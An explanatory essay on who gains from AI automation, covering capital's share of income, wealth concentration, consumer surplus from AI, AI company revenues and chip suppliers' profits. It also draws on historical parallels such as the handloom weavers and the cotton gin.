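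The fall in wages may not last. Each machine now earns its owner more, so owners have a reason to build more of them. More machines, in turn, make the tasks people still do more valuable. In the example, wages return to their old level once the stock of machines has grown by 59 per cent. If owners kept building until each machine earned only what it did before the invention, the stock would be two and a half times its original size and wages would be 26 per cent above their old level.

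Textbook growth models assume that owners will build that much. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021) argue in *Uneven Growth* that this is too optimistic. In their model, people hold more capital only if it pays them more, so automation permanently raises the return on wealth and owners stop building sooner. In the six-task economy, wages would never fully recover if the return settled more than 26 per cent above its old level. Whether displaced workers eventually gain can therefore depend on how willing other people are to save, even with the same technology.

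### Who owns the capital

A larger capital share would matter less for inequality if everyone owned similar amounts of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

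Ownership of listed companies is even more concentrated. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of all publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. If everyone within each wealth group held the same amount, the Gini coefficient for shares would be 0.90. The true figure is higher because holdings also vary within each group.

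The kind of wealth matters as well as the amount. Among the poorer half of Americans, about half of all wealth is property, usually their own home. An ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help build or run AI systems, so Trammell and Patel expect its owner to gain much less from automation than someone with the same amount in shares.

Many AI companies have grown large before selling any shares to the public. Trammell and Patel calculate from Federal Reserve data on non-financial companies that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. They attribute the rise mainly to firms whose value lies in technology rather than equipment. Outsiders find such firms hard to value, and a firm that explains its technology to them can lose its advantage. Large investors can afford to investigate privately. Small savers mostly have to invest through listed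 companies that own part of a private one, as Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. The 19 per cent covers every kind of private firm, so it is evidence of a general trend and does not measure who owns AI. A private company can list its shares later, but early investors may have taken much of the gain by then.

Ownership is also uneven between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once equipment no longer needs workers. Each country's relative income would then depend mostly on how much capital it already had. Natural resources would help a few countries, but they account for only about 5 per cent of world income.

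A country could also have plenty of automation and own little of it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays licence fees to a foreign AI owner, and assumes that the fees stay at roughly an eighth of the country's output. Foreigners gradually use this income to buy other assets, until they hold about 70 per cent of the capital stock. If the fees grow as automation spreads, they end up with nearly all of it. These figures depend heavily on the assumed fees, but the mechanism is plausible for most countries, since they have no frontier AI company. Spreading shares more equally among a country's residents would not bring back income that goes to owners abroad.

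### Why the rich could pull further ahead

Trammell and Patel first consider a fully automated economy in which everyone saves the same fraction of their income, earns the same return and faces the same tax rate. They think inequality would settle at a very high level, with an income Gini of perhaps 0.95. The highest national figure they know of is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Rich people tend to save more of their income and to earn more on each dollar they invest. A large fund can hire better managers and pay the fixed cost of examining a private company. If returns are high, even small differences in saving or returns lead to large gaps in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 20 per cent a year. If one spends half of its return and the other spends a tenth, their fortunes grow by 10 and 18 per cent a year. After thirty years, the second family is about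 eight times as rich as the first.

Such families exist today, but two things hold them back. As long as machines need workers, accumulating capital lowers the return on it and raises the wages of people who own nothing. And people who start with an idea and little money sometimes found companies that overtake old fortunes. Trammell and Patel think full automation would weaken both checks. If AI systems can found companies, the new fortunes go to whoever owns the systems. The gap in returns between rich and poor could still narrow, since AI may also make it easier to value private firms or pool small savings. Differences in saving are therefore a more reliable cause of growing wealth inequality than differences in returns, because they would increase it even if everyone earned the same return.

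Moll and colleagues show that automation can increase inequality by raising the return on wealth, well before machines can do everything. In their model, people build up fortunes over time and sometimes lose them. The return on wealth must exceed the return that would just persuade people to delay spending, and the gap is the product of three numbers: the yearly chance of losing a fortune, a measure of people's reluctance to shift spending between years, and capital's share of income after depreciation. With a 5 per cent chance of loss and a reluctance of 2, raising capital's share from 20 to 40 per cent raises the extra return from 2 to 4 percentage points. Fortunes then grow faster while they last, so the largest get further ahead of the rest.

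Moll and colleagues simulated the automation of routine jobs since 1980 to see how much of recent American inequality it could explain. In the simulation, real wages fell at the bottom and in the middle. An index of inequality among top incomes rose from 0.54 to 0.65, which means that the richest tenth of any top income group went from receiving about 35 per cent of that group's income to about 45 per cent. The simulated rise in inequality is about three quarters of the rise that Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated from American data.

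The match is striking, but Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation in their simulation to account for the whole fall in labour's share of GDP. If growing market power caused some of that fall, automation explains less of the inequality too. Separately, they estimate that the return on investors' wealth, adjusted for economic growth, rose by between 0.7 and 2 percentage points from 1980 to 2007, even as government bonds paid less and less. This fits their theory but does not show that automation caused the rise.

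### Could capital's share reach 100 per cent?

Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could settle at something like 70 per cent. Whether it does, or heads for 100 instead, depends on when investors stop adding machines. They will keep adding them only while the next machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting.

The formula can show where investors would stop adding capital. With an elasticity of 2, the return on an extra unit of capital is 33 per cent at the start and 18 per cent when there are ten units, and it keeps falling towards 11 per cent without going below it. If investors need only 8 per cent, they never stop, and capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. If they need 13 per cent, they stop at about 138 units, when capital's share is about 85 per cent. The percentages come from invented units, but they show why an elasticity above one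 is not enough by itself to push capital's share towards 100 per cent. At an elasticity below one, the return would eventually fall towards zero and accumulation would always stop.

Albrecht's point about obsolescence would make the return that investors require much higher. If a chip loses 30 per cent of its value each year and investors want another 3 per cent for waiting, each new machine must earn 33 per cent of its price a year. Land or energy might also run short and lower what machines can earn.

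The argument from obsolescence is weaker than it looks. A chip loses value when a better one goes on sale for the same money, but the old chip can still do as much work as before. The 33 per cent hurdle includes the loss on last year's chip but not the extra work that the same money buys this year. Albrecht does say that progress makes capital more useful as well as more quickly obsolete, and that the result depends on which effect is larger. Recent prices suggest that the loss is not always large. In 2026 Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. He thinks smarter models have made computing time more valuable. A temporary shortage of chips could also have raised the price, so the H100 does not show what will happen over decades.

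In the table, workers still receive 17 per cent of income when capital is a perfect substitute for labour and there are ten units of capital. Albrecht's further claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless is therefore too strong. A machine that can do someone's job limits their wage to the cost of using the machine for the same work, so the wage can still be high if the machine is expensive to use.

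An early end to accumulation would not be good for workers either. In the formula, wages rise because machines become plentiful, so anything that stops owners from adding machines also stops wages from rising. At an elasticity of 2, workers get 39 per cent of income with ten units of capital and only 17 per cent with a hundred, but their total pay is more than twice as high with a hundred. A worker would be better off in the economy with more capital, at least if political influence did not depend on relative wealth.

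### Would there still be work that pays?

Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, agrees with Albrecht that labour's share of income would fall to zero only under improbably exact conditions. He has also argued that people could find useful work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle Ricardo made famous in his account of trade.

Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or plan 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or plan one lesson. Each lesson the AI plans means ten fewer contracts, while each lesson the person plans means only one fewer. Total output is therefore highest if the person plans lessons and the AI drafts contracts, even though the AI plans lessons ten times as fast.

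Comparative advantage implies that a person can still contribute something, but not that the contribution will pay for food. If people can run as many copies of the AI as they like for $2 an hour, a lesson plan that takes the AI six minutes costs 20 cents, and nobody will pay a person much more for one. Comparative advantage protects wages only while AI time is scarce enough to be expensive. Krier accepts part of this argument. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that he acknowledged the principle is not enough to ensure that people flourish.

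People's pay would be safer if customers wanted a person to do the work. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects spending to shift towards what he calls the "relational sector", much as 40 per cent of American workers once moved off farms into factories and offices. The sector would include parts of other jobs as well as concerts and craft shops. Patients might pay extra for a person to explain their diagnosis, even if they let machines do the rest of the doctor's job.

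Imas tested the preference for human-made work in an experiment where people bought art prints with real money. They would pay much more for a one-off print made by a person than for one made by an AI. When the print was one of 500, they would pay far less for the human-made version, but what they would pay for the AI version did not change. He takes this to mean that buyers want a connection with the artist. If he is right, that connection is hard to sell to many people at once, which would keep such work scarce and possibly well paid.

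Even a weak preference of this kind can direct most spending to labour. Forethought's essay gives an example in which a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of goods from machines and L the quantity of human performances. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and people at most one. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what an extra unit is worth to the buyer, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Labour's share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that buyers will pay very little for more of them.

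Trammell thinks this will slow the fall in labour's share but probably not prevent it, because people keep inventing new things for machines to make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing cars and smartphones, might have predicted that everyone would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A strong brand has not protected older products from newer ones either. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales has fallen from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth now. Human performances also take time to enjoy, so a rich person might turn down even a free ticket if they could spend the evening on something far better.

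Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 per cent of US GDP, so the performing arts are a small base for supporting everyone. Imas's case is stronger under his wider definition, which includes doctors and tutors. But as he told Patel, economists lack the demand data to show how much people will pay to keep a human involved. Even if such work survives and labour keeps a respectable share of income, most of that income might go to a few stars and do little for typical workers.

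### What if owners get 70 per cent?

Some critics reject the forecast's premises, not its economics. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Trammell and Patel assume humans will still own the capital, and governments will still enforce their property rights, even when AI systems can outperform people at everything. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from these assumptions, but doubts that it is bad in itself. He would happily live in great comfort while somebody else owned a galaxy, though he takes seriously the worry that great wealth turns into power.

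His point about comfort is a fair reply to anyone who objects only to the size of the gap. It is less use to people who might not share in the comfort, which could happen long before capital's share neared 100 per cent. Suppose everyone earned the same wage, and income from capital went to people in proportion to the listed shares they own today. If capital's share of all income rose from a third to 70 per cent, the share going to the wealthiest tenth of households would rise from 38 to 68 per cent, and the poorer half's would fall from 34 to 16 per cent. On these figures, output would have to more than double for the poorer half to have as much income as it started with. Actual wages are less equal than this, while homes and pensions spread some kinds of capital more widely than shares.

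## Can cheap AI spread the gains whoever owns it?

People who own no part of a machine can still gain from it as customers when rivals copy it and competition lowers the price. Many people in the AI industry expect AI to have this effect on a vast scale. If it makes tuition, legal advice and software nearly free, the people who could never afford them gain the most, and who owns the AI matters much less. Owners don't have to be generous for this to work, but several of them must compete for the same customers.

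### How much innovators have kept

The best-known evidence is a 2004 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. It estimates that American innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, and that customers got almost all the rest through lower prices.

He first estimated the share of the gains that innovators keep initially. If they kept a lot, profit margins should have widened noticeably whenever productivity grew quickly. In American business outside farming, margins widened only slightly, and his eight versions of the calculation put the initial share between about 5 and 10 per cent, with a central figure of 7 per cent. At that rate, if an invention cuts the cost of a product from $100 to $80, the innovator keeps $1.40 of the $20 saving and the price falls to $81.40.

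Next, he allowed for imitation, expiring patents and better products, which together reduce the extra profit by 20 per cent a year. After five years the innovator in the example keeps about 50 cents, and after ten years about 20 cents, while customers go on saving nearly $20. Finally, he compared the value today of the future profits with the value today of the whole saving, using a discount rate of 10 per cent and economic growth of 3 per cent. He does not show this calculation, and the simplest version gives 1.8 per cent rather than 2.2, but his alternative estimates run from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent, so the difference hardly matters.

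Nordhaus could not estimate the 20 per cent from the same data, so he assumed a figure consistent with how long firms keep renewing their patents. The result is also an average over very different industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his work, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let firms keep a large part of the gain. AI could turn out like either. Rivals have copied one another's models quickly, but few companies can pay to develop a frontier model or make the chips it runs on.

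Nordhaus's attempt to apply his average to the internet companies of the 1990s is a reason for caution. He estimated that if these firms kept 7 per cent of the gains from faster innovation, it could justify about $410 billion of extra market value. Investors had added about $5.8 trillion, which would have made sense only if the firms kept 90 per cent. He was right that shares were overpriced in 2000. But he also expected easy entry and cheap copying to keep profits in the sector low, and several internet and software firms have since become among the most profitable companies in history.

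The 2.2 per cent figure also has a more basic limit, because Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on an investment. A company that puts $100 billion into data centres and earns an ordinary return on them makes no innovator's profit in his sense, however rich its shareholders become. His estimate therefore does not contradict Trammell and Patel, who expect nearly all income to go to owners under full automation. Perfect competition could remove every firm's extra profit while ordinary returns on capital made up all national income. Customers would still benefit from low prices, but only owners would have money to spend.

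### What AI is worth to its users

Many people use AI without paying for it, so sales figures miss much of its value to them. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this consumer surplus directly. The researchers asked each American user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount shows how highly users value AI. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 people in July 2025 and 1,900 in March 2026.

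| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months. (The paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in places, which would make the rise in the median steeper.)

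The mean valuation is about eleven times the median, so a minority of users account for most of the total. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11 or less, while 12 per cent refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, those who refused contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If every user valued AI at the median, the annual total would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The true total might be higher than $172 billion, because the estimate caps each user's valuation at $500 a month.

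Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people who use AI regularly value it far more than those who seldom do, while income made little difference and a college degree made no detectable difference. This supports the abundance argument, since the people who gain most are not simply the rich. The total value has also kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates the estimates, puts it at $183 billion in July 2026. All of the growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

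These answers are hypothetical, since nobody actually had to give up their chatbot. The question also asks people to imagine losing AI while everyone else keeps it. A programmer might refuse $500 to give up AI because she would fall behind her colleagues. That is a good reason for her to want it, but it isn't a gain to programmers as a group. The surplus also leaves out what people lose when others use AI. If a translator values a chatbot at $50 a month but loses $1,000 a month in fees because her clients find it useful too, the survey would record only the $50.

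### How much the AI companies collect

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users capture most of the gain, because AI companies' revenue was much smaller than the surplus. The revenue figure they use, $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, is a forecast the research firm Gartner made in July 2025, and the industry's revenue has since grown to many times that.

According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year in the first eight months of 2026. Americans' consumer surplus from AI rose by 58 per cent between July 2025 and July 2026, so the companies' revenue has grown much faster than the measured benefit to American users.

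Dividing one figure by the other would be a mistake, because the surplus covers only American adults, whereas the revenue comes from all over the world and much of it from businesses. The revenue figures are also run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent month or so to a full year. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that it took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. Still, a comparison with $14.2 billion is no longer enough to show that users get nearly everything.

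Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss was mostly an accounting effect, because the company had issued notes that investors could turn into shares and had to record a cost when the shares became more valuable. Its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, so the loss doesn't show that the company was giving its product away.

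The owners have already gained a great deal from the rising value of their shares. By November 2026 investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars each (Parekh 2026, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*). Those prices make sense only if buyers expect the companies to earn very large profits for a long time. Investors expected the same of internet companies in 2000, so their confidence doesn't prove that the profits will come.

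### Cheap models and expensive chips

Competition among model makers has been fierce. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries, tracks the price of using language models, adjusted for their performance on standard tests. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that this price fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. Eight of them now offer the best performance available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and each usually holds that position for only a few months.

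Open-weight models also push prices down. Anyone can download their trained parameters, so any company with enough chips can sell access to the models, and the price cannot stay far above the cost of running them. Companies with closed models can charge more only for what those models do better.

Customers' bills may not have fallen as much as prices. AI companies charge businesses by the token, a fragment of a word, and the OECD notes that agents, which carry out a task in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots. If an agent uses ten times as many, the bill doubles even after an 80 per cent price cut. The customer may get much more work for the money, but a small firm with a fixed budget could find the best tools harder to afford.

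The larger problem for the abundance argument is that competition can lower profits at one stage of production while companies at another stage keep theirs. The OECD finds far less competition among the companies that supply model makers with computing power. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for the chips that AI relies on most, and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud computing market.

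In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion. For every $100 of sales, it spent about $25 on making and supplying its products and $8 on research, salaries and other running costs. After tax it kept $56. Part of that rewards investors for past risks, but Nvidia would very probably have kept making chips for less, so much of it is what economists call rent. Rivals could eventually compete this rent away, as Nordhaus's average would suggest, but they had not begun to by late 2026. Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, and its gross margin had risen slightly, from 73.4 to 74.8 per cent.

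More of this money will go to the model makers' suppliers. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with some payments running to 2045. A price war among model makers benefits people who use free chatbots, but it can also be very profitable for suppliers, because every model maker needs chips.

### When a lower price for AI means lower pay

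Cheap AI may not benefit everyone who can get it. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the economists Matthew Jackson and Zafer Kanik divide workers into three groups. The first does work that AI can also do, such as routine coding or translation. The second, which includes machine-learning engineers, helps to build AI. The third, which includes nurses, does neither. The cost of AI sets a ceiling on the first group's pay, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. The AI builders' pay rises faster than the economy grows, and the third group's pay keeps pace with it.

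They then compare a competitive AI industry with a monopoly. One simulation leaves out the third group and assumes that only the builders can make AI. The two remaining groups each start with half the output. If AI then becomes four times as productive as it was when firms first found it worth using, their equations give the following results.

| | Before AI | Competitive AI industry | AI monopoly |
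|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 125 | 119 |
| Replaceable workers | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| AI builders | 50 | 100 | 72 |
| AI company's profit | 0 | 0 | 12 |

The economy produces more under competition than under monopoly, but the replaceable workers do worse. A monopolist charges more for AI and sells less of it, which protects their jobs a little. The amounts in the table are quantities of goods, so they already account for lower prices. Under competition, these workers can buy half as much as before, even though the economy is a quarter richer and no AI company makes extra profit.

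Competition produces enough extra output to compensate the replaceable workers. If the government moved 25 to them from the builders, they would be back at 50 and the builders would still have 75, which is 50% more than they began with. Under the monopoly, the builders would keep only 57 after making up the replaceable workers' loss, and at most 69 even if the government also took nearly all the monopolist's profit. Jackson and Kanik therefore favour competition, provided that the government also redistributes. They warn that the government could not rely on taxing monopoly profit alone, because early in the transition the profit is smaller than the workers' loss, as it is in the table.

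Jackson and Kanik's simple model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for some workers and that labour is the only input needed to make it, although the industry spends hundreds of billions on chips. But they point out that the same reasoning applies to any scarce input. If AI depends more on chips, energy and land than on engineers, much of the 100 in the builders' row goes to the owners of those inputs. Judging by Nvidia's accounts, this already seems to be happening.

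So the abundance argument holds for the nurse, whose pay keeps up with the economy while prices fall, but it can fail for the translator, because the falling prices include the price of her own work.

### Who is saving time with AI

AI sold at the same low price is also worth more to some people than to others. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, the economists Fan and Nguyen (2026) matched about a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from February 2026 to occupations, estimated the hours saved, and valued each hour at the local wage for that occupation. Changing existing software, for example, takes an estimated 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. An American programmer earns about $51 an hour, so one such conversation saves about $165 of work.

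Scaled up to all AI chatbots, the time saved was worth about $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of the combined GDP of the 86 countries studied. High-income countries received 96 per cent of that value. The saving was 4.2 per cent of GDP in those countries, 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income ones. Part of the gap in dollars comes from the method, which values an hour saved at less where wages are low. But those wages are not low relative to the country's own GDP, so they don't explain the gap as a share of GDP. The rest reflects how few people in poor countries do the kind of work AI helps with. In Tanzania, fewer than 5 per cent of workers are professionals, and nearly all the gains went to people at the top of the pay scale. In the United States, professionals were 23 per cent of workers and accounted for 84 per cent of the time saved.

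The total is very uncertain. Claude estimated how long each task would take with and without its help, and other plausible assumptions about the number of conversations give totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The data exclude China, where Anthropic does not operate, and companies that connect Claude directly to their own software. Yet even the lowest total is several times the nearly $200 billion a year that customers spend on all generative AI, according to an estimate that You and Bye cite. If that estimate is roughly right, the sellers of AI receive only a small part of the value of the time it saves, much as Nordhaus would have expected.

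The gains may also be spreading. Between November 2025 and February 2026, they became less concentrated among well-paid occupations in 43 of 81 countries, up from 23 in the previous three months. People were using Claude less for software and more for teaching, sales and office work.

However, Fan and Nguyen leave open who gets the value of the time saved. A low price for AI limits what an employer pays the AI company, but it doesn't determine how the employer and the workers divide the hours saved.

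### What low prices cannot do

Suppose a household spends $3,000 a month, of which $1,000 is rent, and AI halves the price of everything else. The household can now live as before on $2,000. If its income has held up, it is much better off. If its income has dropped to $1,500, it is worse off despite the lower prices. If it has no income, it could not cover the rent even if everything else were free.

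Rent is a hard case because nobody can make more land where people want to live. When other people grow richer, they can bid up its price, and data centres need land and electricity too. However, much of the cost of a home is the building, which robots might put up cheaply, and people who do not have to commute could move to where land costs little. If planning rules allow it, housing might become far more affordable. But cheap land elsewhere does little for people who want to live near their families and friends.

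Some other things stay scarce however productive machines become. Only a few people can have the best view in the city or a place at its most prestigious school. The economist Fred Hirsch called these positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), because their value depends on having more than others do. If everyone's income doubles, the prices of these goods rise and the same people get them. This is a weak objection to abundance when the good is a view, since a person can live well without the best one, but it is stronger when rank decides something that matters, such as whose children get the remaining good jobs.

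The most serious problem is the lack of an income. If prices fall by 90 per cent, someone with $2,000 a year can live like someone with $20,000 today, but someone with no income still can't buy anything. Lower prices would, however, make it much cheaper to help. Supporting 100 million people at today's $20,000 standard would cost $2 trillion a year now and $200 billion after such a fall. A modest tax, or small savings, might then be enough to keep people in comfort, though someone would still have to decide to support those who cannot earn.

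### What the industry promises

Elon Musk runs the robot and car maker Tesla and SpaceX, the parent company of the AI developer xAI. At the White House in September 2026, he said AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance, with a "universal high income" and better healthcare for all (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He has also suggested that money might "not even matter" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*). The two predictions are hard to reconcile, since a high income has little point if money does not matter. The first is more plausible, but falling prices alone would not fulfil it, because somebody would have to raise the money for a universal income and hand it out.

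*Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm backs AI companies, thinks money will not matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Jackson and Kanik quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that sharing the gains will involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies in particular. They also quote a call by OpenAI for governments to rely more on taxing capital. It is easy to favour a tax that nobody has yet introduced, but these statements suggest that Khosla, Amodei and OpenAI do not expect the market alone to spread the gains.

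In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked readers to imagine the price of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. The OECD's figures imply that the price of AI models has fallen even faster, halving about once a year, but housing shows no sign of following. Altman's plan combined falling prices with a yearly tax on the value of large companies and privately owned land, with the proceeds shared among all adult citizens.

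## Who gained from earlier labour-saving technologies?

Nordhaus's finding that customers received nearly all the gains from innovation does not show how workers and owners shared those gains, since a mill owner and a weaver both buy cloth. Historians and economists have studied this more directly through changes in wages and profits as machines spread. Workers in industrial countries have gained enormously over two centuries, but the gains have sometimes taken longer than a working life to arrive, and the people whose jobs machines took over often did not benefit.

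### Britain's industrial revolution

Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) compares output per worker in Britain with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the misery of the English working class appeared in 1845. The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and real wages did not grow at all. By the middle of the nineteenth century, labour's share of national income had fallen from about 60 per cent to about half, and the yearly return on capital had risen from roughly 10 per cent to more than 20.

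Allen explains both the pause and its end without political change. The new industries needed machines and mills, and the growing towns needed houses and roads, so capital was scarce and its owners earned more. He puts the elasticity of substitution at only about 0.2 in 1810, so output could not rise much unless capital and productive labour grew together. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment grew as profits did. By about 1850 the capital stock had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages then rose with productivity.

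In this account, high profits paid for the machines that eventually raised wages, but only because those machines needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove that need. Allen's model leaves out the wars with France and the tariffs on imported grain, both of which made food expensive. The model reproduces the pause without them, so they may not have been necessary to cause it, but they could still have made it worse.

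The figure of 46 per cent is probably too high. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated it by the same method and got 39 per cent, and newer data give 38. The rise in real wages is harder to settle, because historians disagree about both pay and prices. Allen's 12 per cent comes from the economic historian Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark found a much larger rise, and so did Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*

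| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's pay with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Wages rose about a third as much as output per worker on Feinstein's figures, but more than output per worker on Clark's, with no pause in wage growth. Allen and Crafts both find Clark's series unconvincing.

Humphries and Weisdorf's higher figure comes from the pay of men hired by the year. They collected 6,800 such payments and added the value of the men's board and lodging. Historians usually estimate annual income by multiplying a labourer's daily pay by an assumed 250 days of work. Comparing the annual payments with daily rates implies that the working year lengthened from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300. If so, some of the extra income was payment for extra work and should not count as a gain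 from machinery.

Crafts also shows that how closely pay kept up with output per worker depends on which prices one uses. Workers spent most of their pay on things like food and rent, while the new industries made goods such as cotton cloth, which kept getting cheaper. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 44 per cent. Pay rose by only 27 per cent relative to the prices of what workers bought, but by 40 per cent relative to the prices of what Britain produced. Labour's share of national income therefore fell only from 61 per cent in 1770 to 59 per cent in 1840. Capital's share rose from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but landowners lost roughly what capitalists gained.

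Some of the gains went to foreigners. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that Britain could buy with a given quantity of exports fell by about 44 per cent. British cloth became steadily cheaper for customers abroad, which fits the abundance argument, but this did little to help Lancashire families buy bread.

Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. The population was also growing about three times as fast as before. He estimates that under the conditions of earlier centuries, such rapid population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. If he is right, the industrial revolution is weak evidence about how a technology that raises productivity quickly would affect wages, though it is still good evidence that famous inventions can take two generations to make much difference to ordinary people's living standards.

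### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show what happened to people in the mechanised trades. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes how two machines had nearly opposite effects on cotton workers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created a great deal of work for weavers, who still used handlooms at home. Their pay rose, and many former spinners became weavers.

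Then weaving was mechanised too. A handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. After allowing for prices, weavers in 1820 earned about a quarter of what they had earned at their peak. Parliament heard in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had once bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods, but bought 103 pounds by the early 1820s. Real wages in the cotton factories also fell, by about a tenth between 1806 and 1820, so factory workers did not receive what the weavers had lost.

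Overcrowding probably started the fall in handloom weavers' pay, and the power loom then prevented a recovery. Average pay in the cotton industry fell by a quarter between 1806 and 1815. Factory pay was steady, so the weavers' pay must have dropped. Machines did not yet compete with many of them. In 1813 Britain had just 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers, and the early machines were hardly faster than a handloom. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and people kept entering the trade until there were 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820. By 1850, according to Crafts, only 43,000 were left.

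The economist James Bessen, whose work Liu summarises, argues that machines add jobs to an industry while people want much more of its product than they can afford. When cloth gets cheaper, for example, sales rise so much that the industry hires more workers. Once people have as much cloth as they want, further automation only removes jobs. This helps predict the number of jobs, but the new jobs often go to different people from those who did the old ones. Factory owners hired mostly women and children to tend the power looms, partly because they were cheaper and easier to control than the men who had worked at home.

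### The cotton gin

The British mills got most of their raw cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew it. In 1794 Eli Whitney patented an improved cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds. He told his father that one man and a horse could now do more work than fifty men using the old machines. According to Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004), he thought saving so much manual labour might end slavery.

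The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but not in planting or picking it. It made cotton profitable across a vast inland area, so planters wanted more land and more enslaved people to work it. The US National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* counts six slave states in 1790 and fifteen in 1860.

Picking became far more productive as well. Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, used the records of 142 plantations to show that the amount an enslaved person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They credit better varieties of cotton, while the historian Edward Baptist attributes the rise to systematic torture. Either way, the pickers received no wages. Slaveholders paid more for enslaved people as picking became more productive. Adjusted for inflation, the price of an enslaved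 man of prime working age rose by 1.9 per cent a year from 1804 and had nearly tripled by 1860, even though cotton was getting cheaper.

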